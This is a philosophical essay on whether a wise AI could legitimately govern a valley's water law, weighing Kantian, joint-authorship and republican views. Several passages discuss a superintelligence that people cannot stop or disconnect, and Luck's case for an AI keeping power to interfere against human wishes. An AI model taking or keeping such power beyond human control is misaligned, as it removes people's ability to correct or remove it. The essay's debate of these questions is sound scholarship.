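Kant holds that rulers must make only laws that a whole people could have agreed to. This test comes from his idea of an original contract, the agreement by which a people unites under common laws. He says that the contract never took place and did not need to, but that the idea of it still binds lawmakers. A law can pass this test even if the people would vote it down today. Kant's example is a war tax. If it falls on everyone in proportion, subjects cannot call it unjust merely because they think the war unnecessary, since the war may be unavoidable. If it burdens some landowners and exempts others of the same class, a whole people could never agree to it.

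The AI's division of the water would easily pass Kant's test of whether a whole people could accept a law. It requires a sacrifice from the farms, but for reasons a farmer could accept, and it exempts nobody. Less wise lawmakers can also pass this test, however, which is a difficulty for the AI's defenders. Kant thinks a legislator may misjudge whether a law is prudent, but not whether it is rightful, because the idea of the contract gives him an infallible standard for that. If Kant is right, the AI surpasses a decent assembly only in prudence, in matters such as groundwater and drought, and prudence gives nobody a right to rule. Kant was surely too confident, since people disagree bitterly about what a whole people could accept, and a wise AI might judge that better too. But this would show only that the AI has more to teach an assembly, which could learn it by taking advice.

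Permanent rule by the AI is much harder to justify under Kant's test. Kant considers a contract that would fix a people's religious doctrines for ever, and so prevent its descendants from gaining further insight or correcting old mistakes. He concludes that it would be void because it would conflict with the purpose of mankind. Defenders of the AI's rule can reply that the AI would leave no mistakes to correct, but they would still have to explain how later generations could gain political insight of their own if their conclusions could never change a law.

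Kant applies the test to kings as well as assemblies. In *Towards Perpetual Peace* (1795), he distinguishes who holds supreme power from how they govern, so a monarch can govern in a republican spirit, by the kind of laws that a free people would make for itself. His example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who at least said that he was only the highest servant of the state. A wise AI would meet this standard better than Frederick, who invaded Silesia within months of taking the throne.

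### Acceptable for now

A Kantian can therefore reach two verdicts on an AI that already rules. The first is that its rule is provisionally acceptable. Citizens should obey its laws as long as a people could have agreed to them, and they may criticise but not rebel. Kant's ban on rebellion is absolute and protects even tyrants, because no judge stands above both people and ruler to settle their disputes. Under Kant's ban, the valley would have to persuade the AI to step down, whereas Rousseau's citizens could dismiss a king whenever they liked.

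The other verdict is that the AI has a standing duty to do so. In section 52 of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant calls a pure republic the only constitution that accords with right, and requires those in power to move the state towards it, gradually if necessary. A wise AI would presumably recognise this duty. It would teach the valley's citizens to draft a water law, hand over the easier decisions first, and aim to become their adviser.

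Scholars disagree about how much that republic demands. On Ripstein's reading, as the chapter on independence in Brecher and Hirsch presents it, officials must give the people laws that the people could give themselves. Citizens entrust lawmaking to these officials, though Ripstein at one point calls them chosen representatives. If that is all Kant asks, an AI that the people had chosen might already qualify. The chapter argues that Kant asked for more from 1795 onwards. Citizens must actually adopt the laws, through delegates who speak for them, and these must also be laws that the people could give themselves.

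The later texts support the chapter, since Kant calls citizens "co-legislating" members of the state and says that laws should spring from their own will. But his change of mind was less abrupt than the dates suggest, because *On the common saying* contains both the hypothetical test and the statement that an individual will cannot legislate for a commonwealth. Kant seems to have reconciled them by treating the test as a rule for whoever holds power and the statement as a description of who ought to hold it. The two verdicts on the AI can be reconciled in the same way.

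Provisional rule usually ends when a people is ready to govern itself. The valley's citizens might become competent lawmakers and still never match the AI. Kant's reasons for waiting would then no longer apply, because they concern whether a people can live under laws of its own making, not whether those laws would be the best available. The citizens would have to take over and accept somewhat worse laws. They might not want to, because, as Kant observes, a long-standing constitution accustoms people to judge their happiness and their rights by the way things are, so they stay content with what they have.

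The handover also could not be provisional. Kant argues, in a remark plainly about Louis XVI, that when the king let the people's representatives deal with his debts, sovereignty passed to the people for good. By the same reasoning, an AI that let the citizens legislate for ten years could not rightfully take the power back, even if it judged the results disappointing.

The AI's defenders can exploit an embarrassing feature of Kant's republic, which denies the vote to servants, shop assistants, day labourers and all women. Kant calls these people passive citizens. They live under laws that others make, and their only protection in lawmaking is that the laws must be ones they could have agreed to. Kant thus accepted for most adults the position that a wise AI would put everyone in. A modern Kantian has to reject the exclusion, as the innate right of every human being already seems to require.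 Even Kant thought it justified only if passive citizens could work their way up to active status, a condition he did not apply to women. Under the AI's command, nobody in the valley could work their way up, because there would be no active status to reach.

### Would the argument condemn majorities too?

Robert Paul Wolff uses Kant's idea of autonomy to argue, in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), that no state has legitimate authority. He holds that accepting a ruler's authority means doing something because the ruler has ordered it. An autonomous person may do what a ruler orders, but only because she has judged for herself that she should. Wolff concludes that she cannot accept anyone's authority without giving up her autonomy, which he thinks she has a duty to keep.

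Wolff allows one exception, a direct democracy in which everyone votes on every law and every vote is unanimous. Each citizen then obeys only what she has willed. He suggested attaching voting machines to television sets so that a large country could decide its laws directly. But the first dissenting vote ends the arrangement, since the dissenter has to obey a law she rejected. Wolff argues that if we give up on autonomy in politics, we have no general reason to prefer majority rule to a benevolent dictator, and a promise to obey the majority binds us no more than a promise to obey a king.

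Wolff's argument counts against rule by the wise AI, but it gives democrats no reason to prefer an assembly. The comparison might even favour the AI. Suppose 60 of the valley's 100 voters support the assembly's division of the water, and 90 would support the AI's if they thought it through. If heteronomy meant living under a law that one's own will rejects, 40 people would be heteronomous under the assembly and 10 under the AI.

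Kant replies to the outvoted citizen that everyone must agree to decide by majority, even though they will not agree on each law. He places this agreement in the original contract, so it is a hypothetical agreement that people could make. A defender of rule by a wise AI can argue that if a hypothetical agreement to obey majorities binds the dissenter, a hypothetical agreement to obey the AI might bind her too.

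To stop the same argument from justifying rule by the AI, a Kantian has to appeal to equality. A farmer who loses a vote today had the same power over her neighbours as each of them had over her, and she will have it again at the next vote. Under the AI, she obeys a lawmaker whom neither she nor anyone else can bind. This difference doesn't depend on whether she agrees with the law, so it remains even if the AI pleases 90 voters and the assembly only 60. Appealing to equality also means giving up Wolff's demand that each person be the author of every law she obeys.

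The chapter on two conceptions of freedom in Brecher and Hirsch answers the anarchist more directly. A person's own reason requires her to accept other people's authority to make laws, but only as far as everyone's freedom depends on it. The wise AI's authority could meet this condition in a valley where farmers and townspeople were shooting at each other over the sluices and could not hold an assembly. Once they can meet and vote, their freedom no longer depends on the AI making their laws.

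## Joint authorship: self-rule as making the laws together

The Kantian objection to rule by a wise AI is that the AI would bind people who could not bind it in return. A people might accept this for the sake of better laws, unless they gain something by making the laws themselves. Lovett and Zuehl argue that they do, because making laws together is good in itself for citizens, much as it is good for a person to choose their own career.

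### Part author of one's life

Lovett and Zuehl start from the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is part author of her own life. Her choices shape her life, so it comes to reflect her purposes and priorities. A lottery might assign a woman a husband whom she grows to love, and a ministry might assign her a better career than she would have picked. On this view she would still miss something, because she chose neither. She may like her life, but to be its author she must also have caused it to be that way.

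Nobody can choose a country's tax rates the way she chooses a career. Lovett and Zuehl see liberal rights and democratic institutions as two ways of connecting what people choose with how they live. Rights protect each person's private choices, and democracy lets citizens' choices shape the laws they share.

However, a single vote almost never decides an election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance that it would for the 2008 American presidential election, using state-by-state forecasts from the week before. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state's vote would then be a tie. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. Even in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where a vote was most likely to matter,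 the chance was about 1 in 10 million. At the average rate, someone who voted in fifteen such elections would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of ever deciding one.

Lovett and Zuehl reply that a vote can help cause a result without deciding it. Suppose the river valley passes a water law by 60 votes to 40. If any one supporter had stayed at home, the law would still have passed, by 59 to 40. If only decisive votes were causes, none of the 60 supporters would have helped pass the law, which is absurd. Citing the philosopher Alvin Goldman, they call each winning vote a partial cause.

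That answers the worry about causation, but not a related one about control. Niko Kolodny and Jason Brennan, who wrote *Against Democracy*, both point out that a citizen only has a say in who governs, whereas she decides for herself whom to marry. Lovett and Zuehl concede this, but argue that people can jointly author something that none of them controls. If authorship required individual control, democracy could never provide it, because citizens who disagree cannot all control the same law.

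### Intending something together

Two housemates who decide to paint their house blue share what philosophers call a joint intention. Lovett and Zuehl adapt their account of it from the philosopher Michael Bratman, and it has three conditions:

1. Each housemate aims at their painting the house blue together.
2. Each has a plan to contribute, and the plans are compatible. One will paint the front and back, and the other the sides.
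3. They are mutually responsive, so each will do her part only if she thinks the other will do hers. In a larger group, this has to be true of most members, and each needs to expect enough of the others to join in.

If these attitudes result in a blue house in the normal way, the housemates are its joint authors, even if neither ever wanted to paint it alone.

To apply this to a law, Lovett and Zuehl imagine that by 1932 many Democratic voters aimed to create Social Security together and planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt, provided enough others seemed likely to do the same. If their votes led to his election, large Democratic majorities in Congress and the 1935 law, those voters were joint authors of Social Security.

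The third condition is the hardest to find in a real electorate. Many people vote out of habit or duty and would do so even if their candidate had no chance, so they are not responsive to anyone. Lovett and Zuehl also admit that accounts of joint intention usually require everyone to know that the conditions hold, which is too much to ask of millions of strangers. They think a weaker requirement would be enough but do not supply one.

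Lovett and Zuehl argue that a person's degree of authorship depends on how much the shared intention influences the law, and an intention can be very influential because millions share it. A voter among 300 million is therefore not limited to 1/300,000,000 of the authorship, which would hardly be worth having. Each person needs only some influence of her own, as each atom in a thrown brick contributes to breaking the window.

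This seems to imply that a woman would lose nothing if the whole country voted on whom she should marry, since she would be a joint author of the choice. Lovett and Zuehl answer that she would often lose the vote, and that even when she won she could easily have lost. This is a good answer, but it means that citizens' authorship of the laws is much less secure than their authorship of their private lives.

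Authorship also requires that people's intentions be authentic, which they are not if someone has manipulated them into their convictions. People also need several options that they find acceptable and that differ in ways they care about. Five hundred nearly identical cereals don't give a shopper enough variety, and a man who must become an engineer or be shot has no acceptable alternative. A group must also be able to coordinate on its options. The labourers who built the pyramids could not have decided together to go home, because the first to suggest it would have been killed.

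### The three arrangements in the valley

People in the valley could give the AI control over their water, have it draft a plan for dividing the water for ratification, or ask it only for advice. Lovett and Zuehl's conditions distinguish these three arrangements.

| Condition | Command | Ratification | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared aim | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Compatible plans | Only plans to obey | Plans to pass or reject the draft | Plans to pass any division |
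| Mutual responsiveness | Only in obeying | In voting | In proposing, bargaining and voting |
| Causing the law | Fails | Holds for its adoption, not its details | Holds |
| Authentic intentions | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Adequate options | Fails | Doubtful | Holds while people can judge the alternatives |

Under command, the valley's people might all want the farms to have 50 units, the towns 30 and the wetlands 20. Each might also keep to her share on condition that her neighbours keep to theirs. Lovett and Zuehl discuss a similar case, the American army that helped liberate France in 1944. Privates and generals presumably shared that goal, but the privates could not have agreed among themselves to invade Belgium instead, since anyone who urged it would have faced a court martial. So they were not governing themselves. The valley's people are in the same position, because the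 AI would have issued its division whatever they wanted and they could not have replaced it.

A more obliging AI might find out what the citizens jointly intend and enact exactly that, so their intentions would be among the causes of the law. But Lovett and Zuehl remark that people may not count as expressing their joint intentions if a third party constantly arranges the world so that those intentions come true. They admit that they cannot define the normal kind of causation missing here, but the housemates example illustrates the idea. If a neighbour overhears the housemates' plan and paints the house blue while they are out, they get what they intended because they intended it, but they have not painted the house.

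Voters in a parliamentary system don't make the laws directly either. Lovett and Zuehl accept representatives as long as voters can choose ones who share their views or punish those who depart from them, because voters then carry out their own plans through parliament. The obliging AI, by contrast, carries out its own plan, which for now includes giving people what they want. If the citizens could easily dismiss it, they would resemble a small society whose elders rule only while everyone accepts them. Lovett and Zuehl say that the people in such a society author the elders' rule but not the elders' decisions, unless the people determine those too.

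Ratification gives citizens more, since those who vote for the draft can be joint authors of its adoption, but they had no part in setting the figure at 50 rather than 52. They can also only adopt the draft or keep last year's division. If last year's division would leave the poorest streets without water, the people who live there may see only one acceptable choice, and on Lovett and Zuehl's account this diminishes their authorship even if they vote for the draft gladly.

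Advice from the AI can satisfy every condition, because it only adds to the assembly's options. But those options shrink if the members rely on the AI so much that they can no longer work out an alternative.

### The people who lose the vote

When the assembly rejects the AI's advice and gives the farms 65 units, the people who wanted that allocation are its authors. Lovett and Zuehl accept that those who lose a vote enjoy less self-government than those who win it, and that a deeply divided society has less self-government overall.

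They offer the losers two consolations. First, most losers have won before, and since each government changes only part of the law it inherits, they remain authors of much of the law still in force. Second, people who disagree about details may agree on the general character of a policy. British citizens who argue over whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service can still be joint authors of the service's existence.

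The first consolation doesn't help the valley's towns if the farming districts outvote them every year. On the second, the townspeople may have jointly authored the valley's practice of sharing its water by law, and perhaps its decision to settle the shares by vote. Lovett and Zuehl say that authoring a procedure falls far short of authoring its results. So a household with no water in August gets very little of the joint authorship that is supposed to compensate it.

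The household could complain that the farming districts have too many seats, but that complaint rests on equality, which Lovett and Zuehl treat as a largely separate value. They think even Mill's scheme of extra votes for the educated is compatible with democratic autonomy. They still think equality and joint authorship support each other, because laws determine much of what citizens expect of one another, and relations between equal citizens, like friendships, are better when the people in them can shape those expectations.

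Lovett and Zuehl also leave open whether self-government is valuable when people use it badly. They do not think a choice must be justified for someone to be its author, but they are open to the idea that a morally bad life may be even worse for being self-authored. If so, the farmers' authorship of the 65 units may not benefit even the farmers.

### Is self-rule only a protection?

Another tradition values self-government as a protection against state coercion. On this view, the state's threats of force make people unfree unless its commands express their own will. Lovett and Zuehl attribute the view to the political philosopher Anna Stilz, who holds that state coercion presumptively threatens autonomy, but that people can remain autonomous under political power if it reflects their own judgements about how, and by whom, they should be governed.

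Abizadeh (2010) gives a version of the argument in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*. The state's laws authorise force and threaten punishment, so they coerce everyone subject to them. Coercion presumptively invades autonomy, so those subject to the laws have a right to take part in making them. This applies even to someone who never intends to break the law. Abizadeh describes a happy servant whose enlightened master gives her plenty of good options. She has no wish to leave, but he would beat her if she tried, and this threat already invades her independence.

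Lovett and Zuehl object that only agents can coerce, so this view implies that people would lose no self-rule if an algorithm replaced their legislature. But even if an algorithm cannot coerce anyone, the police who enforce its laws can, and Abizadeh counts both the threat and the use of force as coercion. If officers drag a farmer away from her sluice, she has the same complaint whether a parliament or an algorithm wrote the rule.

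Two other cases distinguish the views better. In the first, everyone in the valley obeys the AI willingly, and there are no penalties or police. The defensive view then gives no reason to object, but the citizens still have not made their laws. In the second, there are police, and everyone sincerely judges that the AI should govern. The coercion then reflects the citizens' judgement about who should rule them, so it may satisfy Stilz's condition. Lovett and Zuehl would answer that endorsing a ruler is not the same as authoring its laws. They can therefore object to a kind of rule by AI that the defensive view might permit, but only if they show that authorship is good for people who are content without it.

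Besides her defensive argument, Stilz appeals in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* to people's "maker" interests in taking part in shared political projects that they value. A colonial administration might have governed well and still left those interests unsatisfied. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, she argues that people can have a right to make decisions that greatly affect others. A woman with four suitors need not let them vote on whom she marries. The Navajo Nation may choose its schools' teaching language, even though textbook sellers and English teachers have money at stake. But Stilz holds that justice limits such rights, so a majority that leaves its neighbours without water may have exceeded its own.

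### Does a people have a will to express?

Some philosophers treat the people as a single agent with a will of its own, distinct from the will of any citizen. Self-government would then be that agent's autonomy. Lovett and Zuehl find it mysterious why its autonomy should be good for the citizens, since that will is by definition not theirs.

It is also hard to say what such an agent wants, even when we know everyone's opinions. Suppose three voters must decide whether to give the wetlands 20 units rather than 10. They agree that the wetlands should get 20 only if the groundwater is falling and the wetlands would refill it.

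| Voter | Is the groundwater falling? | Would the wetlands refill it? | Give the wetlands 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shopkeeper | Yes | No | No |
| Miller | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

Each voter is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by accepting both reasons for giving the wetlands 20 units and then refusing to do it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The wetlands get 10 units if the three vote on the conclusion, but 20 if they vote on the two reasons and act on the results. The voters hold the same opinions under both methods, so we cannot tell from those opinions alone which result is the people's will.

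This is a problem for the view that a vote reveals what a collective agent already wants, but less of a problem for joint authorship. The shopkeeper and the miller can jointly intend to keep the wetlands at 10 for different reasons, just as two housemates can both want a blue house for different reasons. But if the three vote on the reasons, they get a law that only the farmer wanted. The other two may have helped author the method, but Lovett and Zuehl consider that a poor substitute for authoring the law.

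An AI adviser could help by convincing the shopkeeper that the wetlands would refill the groundwater, and the miller that the groundwater was falling. All three would then want 20 units and could be joint authors of the law. An AI in command would reach the same figure without asking them.

Disagreement about values can make majority voting inconclusive even when nobody is wrong about the facts. Condorcet showed that majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose there are 10 spare units, which must all go to one place. The farmer ranks the farms first, then the towns, then the wetlands. The shopkeeper ranks the towns first, then the wetlands, then the farms. The miller ranks the wetlands first, then the farms, then the towns. The farms beat the towns, the towns beat the wetlands and the wetlands beat the farms, each by two votes to one.

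Such a circle gives a lot of power to whoever drafts the proposals. If the farms had the spare units last year, a draft that gives them to the wetlands will pass and one that gives them to the towns will fail. If the wetlands had them, a draft for the towns will pass. Under ratification, the AI would therefore choose which majority gets its way, even if its intentions were good.

### Ruling by shared reasons

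In *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy*, Neufeld (2018) uses Bratman's theory to explain how citizens can rule as a body without forming a collective mind. He builds on John Rawls's view that citizens should settle fundamental political questions by public reasons, which people of different religions and philosophies can all accept. Neufeld argues that citizens who share a policy of giving weight only to such reasons form a "civic people". A hiring committee does something similar when its members agree to ignore how likeable the candidates are.

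Neufeld proposes a way for millions of strangers to be responsive to one another. Judges, legislators and candidates give their reasons in public, so others can check whether they keep to the policy. Ordinary citizens need to know only that enough of their fellow citizens hold officials to it, for instance by voting against those who break it. This is more believable than each voter adjusting to every other.

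Neufeld distinguishes two elements of full political autonomy. Citizens need the rights and resources to take part in decisions as rough equals, and the decisions must rest on reasons they find acceptable. A wise AI that published acceptable reasons for every law could provide the second element without the first, so by Neufeld's standard the people under its command would lack full political autonomy. But his shared policy covers only constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. A civic people might remain one if it let an AI set the timetable for opening the sluices, though probably not if the AI decided whether poor households had water.

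Neufeld's criticism of a rival theory applies even more directly to the AI. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier hold that a coercive law is justified only if each member of the public has conclusive reasons of her own to accept it, which may differ from everyone else's. They say that each citizen is both subject and legislator when this condition is met. Neufeld objects that human citizens and politicians could hardly ever know whether a law meets the condition, because they would have to understand everyone's religion and philosophy. A wise AI might be able to know this. But he also objects that this is a very passive kind of legislating, since it requires nothing of most citizens. That objection applies in full to rule by the AI, because everyone in the valley could count as a legislator without taking any part in making the laws.

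### Citizens who know too little

If authorship requires citizens to act, it matters how well they understand what they are doing. Lovett (2020), in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, considers what would follow if political scientists' gloomier findings were right. Most Americans surveyed in 1954 could not name any branch of the federal government. In an experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, people who could choose which arguments about gun control to read mostly chose those for their own side, and came away with more extreme opinions. Gabriel Lenz studied the effects of a televised debate in October 2000 in which George W. Bush and Al Gore argued about letting people invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market. About 70 percent of the public had favoured the idea, but almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who learned that he opposed it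 came to oppose it too.

Lovett argues that these failings damage autonomy in two ways. To choose autonomously, people have to know what they are choosing, and their choice has to be suitably independent of other people's influence. A graduate who knows only that banking involves money and philosophy involves books has little autonomy in choosing between them. This is true even if her ignorance is voluntary. Someone who studied both careers and then took a pill to forget what she had learned would choose less autonomously than if she had not taken it.

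Equality cannot explain what is wrong here, because the problem would remain if everyone were equally ignorant. Lovett imagines a democracy where citizens know nothing and believe whatever politicians tell them, but the politicians are all competent and benevolent. Elections change who holds office, and the policies are always excellent. He thinks this differs little from rule by a benevolent dictator.

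Giving experts more power deprives citizens of democratic autonomy, which is a weighty reason not to do it. Lovett concludes that this reason loses much of its force if citizens already have little such autonomy, though equality may still be a reason to refuse. He does not claim to have proved the gloomy findings, but he is inclined to believe them. If he is right, the people of an actual democracy would lose less under a wise AI than the idea of joint authorship suggests.

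He and Zuehl qualify this argument in a later paper. They argue that people may be owed the chance to govern themselves whether or not they will use it well, just as parents owe their adult children the chance to make their own decisions even when the children's wills are not authentic. Ignorance is also a matter of degree, and people can learn. Handing lawmaking to an AI would make the existing loss permanent and remove most of the reason to learn.

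An AI that only advised could make citizens better authors by telling them what their choices would lead to. But it would have to do more than announce the right answer. Lovett worries about people who adopt their party's line, because parties are often wrong and following them does not reliably lead to correct opinions based on good reasons. The wise AI is always right, so a farmer who adopts its line will have a correct opinion. But if she votes for 50 units only because the AI recommended it, she lacks the reasons for that opinion, and she would have voted just as readily for 40 if the AI had recommended that.

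## Freedom from a master: does a friendly AI dominate?

Someone who doesn't want to help write the laws may still not want a master. Republicanism, the view that freedom means having no master, goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Republicans need not share Lovett and Zuehl's claim that making laws together is good in itself. They object to the power a wise AI would have over people, however well it used that power.

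### The kindly slave-owner

Suppose a slave has a kind owner who lets him choose his work, keep his earnings and travel where he likes. If freedom only requires that nobody interferes with him, he is free. Philip Pettit, who has done most to revive the Roman view of freedom, holds in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that the slave is not free, because he does all these things by his owner's permission and would have to stop if the owner changed his mind. Pettit finds the same relation in modern life. An employer who could sack a woman for her political opinions has power over what she says, even if he lets her speak freely at election time.

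Sparrow (2023) applies the idea to AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starting from Pettit's 1997 definition of domination. Under that definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

Having the capacity to interfere is enough, even if the agent is very unlikely to use it, but some agent must have it now. A neighbour who holds a key to a farmer's sluice dominates her. If nobody has a key but somebody might cut one next year, she faces only a risk, which Pettit thinks should worry her only to the extent that it is probable. He also holds that agents must know about their power in order to dominate, so a neighbour who doesn't know that the old key in his shed fits her sluice does not dominate her.

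Interference includes removing or penalizing one of a person's options, misleading her about it, and threatening to do any of these. Under the 1997 definition, interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the agent to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them.

The choices that matter most are what republicans call the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection in these choices if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

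### Sharing control of the state

Republicans rely mainly on law to prevent domination. A good law takes away a husband's power over his wife, whereas his good nature leaves that power intact. But a state that can restrain husbands and employers could itself become everyone's master. To prevent this, Pettit argues, citizens must be free to leave, and the state must treat like cases alike. Citizens must also share control over the laws it imposes on everybody, by electing legislators and by contesting decisions in the courts, the media and the streets.

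Their control must be equal enough to pass what he calls the tough-luck test. If the government builds a prison behind a woman's house, she should have good reason to think that she was merely unlucky, and that the decision did not depend on officials' hostility or indifference to her. The river valley's assembly probably fails this test. The farming districts hold most of the seats, so households that run out of water in August have little reason to think they were merely unlucky.

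Pettit designed the tough-luck test for a system that citizens control together, and under the wise AI's command they control nothing. Farmers who get 50 units from the AI instead of the assembly's 65 could call that tough luck, since the AI bears them no ill will, but that wouldn't show they are free from a master. The AI alone would still choose the laws, even if it let everyone leave and treated every district alike.

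Niko Kolodny objects that a people strong enough to control the state could also dominate any individual. Pettit replies that drivers can avoid collisions by all following the rules of the road without having a joint plan for attacking cyclists. Voters can likewise dismiss a government without being able to organise the persecution of one person. This is a fair answer to the fear that a whole people will persecute an individual. It is a weaker answer for the towns, because voting gives the farming districts a joint plan for taking the towns' water.

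Ingham and Lovett (2022), in *Domination and democratic legislation*, argue that any legislative authority, however democratic, creates a new site of domination. (This is Frank Lovett, not the Adam Lovett who wrote with Zuehl.) If they are right, democratic citizens are dominated too, and republicans have to ask whether the AI's subjects would be dominated more. A wise AI would dominate everyone, but its subjects would dominate one another less, because its laws would protect wives, tenants and employees better than any parliament's.

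### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said of a future in which computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that we should want to be the family pet. Sparrow thinks this would be a disaster even if the owners were kind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his argument in numbered premises, which in simpler words are:

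1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. In that case, we should also want there to be nothing with the power to interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.

It follows that we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Sparrow concludes that if research on AI might produce one, we have strong reason to stop the research.

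The first three premises rest on Pettit's account of freedom, and Sparrow concentrates on the fourth. Writers on superintelligence generally assume it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If so, only its own wishes would keep it from harming us. We would be like a dog that has the run of the house because its owner is fond of it.

A friendly AI might ask people what they want, listen to their deliberations and then carry out their wishes. Sparrow sees some merit in this suggestion, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must listen to the people's arguments, and the people must be able to stop their rulers if those arguments fail to convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing them. People might be unable to stop a superintelligence, however patiently it listened to them.

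This argument depends on the machine's power, not its wisdom. The valley's AI could be a better legislator than any human and still run on a computer that the valley could disconnect. If the citizens can remove it whenever it fails to convince them, Sparrow's reason for calling it a master no longer applies. But if the valley gave it command and abolished every means of taking that power back, the citizens would have a master even if the machine were bad at defending itself.

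Sparrow also considers an AI that would never turn on us. He says that if it merely never wants to harm us, it still dominates us, because it could harm us if it did want to. Human freedom would require an AI that could not act against our interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would count as an agent. The limits would also lock in any mistake in the AI's idea of our interests.

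The wise AI might escape these doubts, since it is incorruptible by stipulation and makes better decisions than we do. But Sparrow concedes more than he needs to. Luck quotes a later formula of Pettit's, on which interference is arbitrary when the person subject to it does not control it. An AI incapable of injustice would still give the farms 50 units even if everyone in the valley wanted something else, so on this formula it would dominate them.

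But republicans who avoid the problem this way lose much of what made the slave's case so persuasive. Unlike the slave with his owner, the farmers would not have to watch the AI's moods and would have no good reason to fear or flatter it, so they might even pass the eyeball test. Their remaining complaint is that they do not control their lawmaker, which is much closer to the complaint that they do not make their own laws.

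### God as a friendly superintelligence

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but denies that this must be bad. He first shows that Sparrow's argument works just as well against God. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in our choices even if he never did, and we could neither overthrow him nor look him in the eye as an equal. This God is also unable to want anything immoral, yet people do not usually deny that he is an agent, so a machine with fixed good desires might be an agent too.

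Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God. People who would like God to exist, including some atheists, have to reject one of the premises. Luck rejects the first premise, that we should want to be free, if "free" means completely free.

Luck asks us to imagine that technology has made humanity so decadent that it decides to attack every civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI that cannot act against human interests would not stop humanity from destroying or dominating all other sentient life, but an AI that can would step in. The second AI dominates us, yet Luck thinks it is clearly the better one to have. He says we should want an agent that optimises our freedom by giving us as much as it can while keeping the power to interfere when that is right. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some dominating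 power over their children because removing it would deprive the children of care and intimacy. Luck claims only that domination is sometimes acceptable, not that adults are like children, and he is not confident that a real AI would be the right kind of agent.

The comparison with God counts against Sparrow's claim that we should not want such a being to exist, but it gives weaker support to being ruled by one. Someone can hope for a God who leaves the water law to the valley, whereas the AI under command does not leave it to anyone. The decadent civilisation is also a special case, because its victims are outsiders whom somebody has to protect. It supports a power to prevent atrocities, which is much narrower than a power to write every law.

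Luck himself says that interference must do enough good to justify the loss of freedom. He would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding a child a little too harshly. By that standard, the AI might step in when households had no water and otherwise let the assembly make its mistakes, which would mean declining most of the power it would have if it were in command.

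### Can an algorithm be a master?

Bad weather can ruin a farmer but cannot dominate her, because it is not an agent. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that republicans should welcome automated systems because they have no wills either. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has some discretion, so the people he meets depend on how he uses it. A machine that applies a fixed rule has no such discretion and no moods, so people don't need to win its favor.

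Sparks and Jayaram discuss how to apply laws, not how to make them. They also admit that a machine can carry out the will of whoever installed it, as when a bank automates its lending to suit the bankers. To prevent this, they require that the people's representatives introduce the system, that citizens can contest its decisions, and that those decisions depend only on factors everyone can accept. An AI in command would fail the second requirement.

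The legislative algorithm is a harder case for republicans. Lovett and Zuehl object, against both Pettit and Stilz, that a mere algorithm cannot coerce anyone. If it cannot dominate anyone either, a republican should not regret replacing the legislature with it.

Republicans could reply that the algorithm is an agent, but even if it is, it probably does not dominate anyone, because it has no power to interfere at will. Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably achieves a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them. That includes a team of lifeguards with a fixed drill for each emergency, and the algorithm seems to fit the description at least as well as they do. The lifeguards would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. They could then turn away a swimmer because they disliked her, whereas the algorithm can only produce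 the law that its inputs require.

Some republicans think that domination does not require a dominator. Sparks and Jayaram describe Dorothea Gädeke's example of a mugger in the park of a sexist society. He could overpower both men and women, but she argues that he does not dominate the men, because he would face punishment for attacking them. On her view, domination depends on the unequal standing that a society gives people, and a whole system can dominate. This view does not show that the legislative algorithm dominates, because the algorithm gives everyone the same standing.

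The wise AI differs from the algorithm if it weighs what people want and then decides by its own judgement. Sparks and Jayaram make an exception in a footnote for highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. Republicans can therefore object to the wise AI while finding little wrong with the algorithm. So Lovett and Zuehl's example is a good argument that people would lose more than freedom from domination, but it gives no reason to think the wise AI would leave them free. It is still odd for republicans to treat the two so differently, since a farmer could get the same order for 50 units from either and be unable to tell which had sent it.

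### Nobody above anybody else

Kolodny and the philosopher Daniel Viehoff explain the value of democracy through equality. As Lovett and Zuehl summarise them, Kolodny thinks that unequal political power creates a social hierarchy like hereditary caste, and Viehoff thinks that equal power is part of certain relationships between equals that are valuable in themselves, as friendships are.

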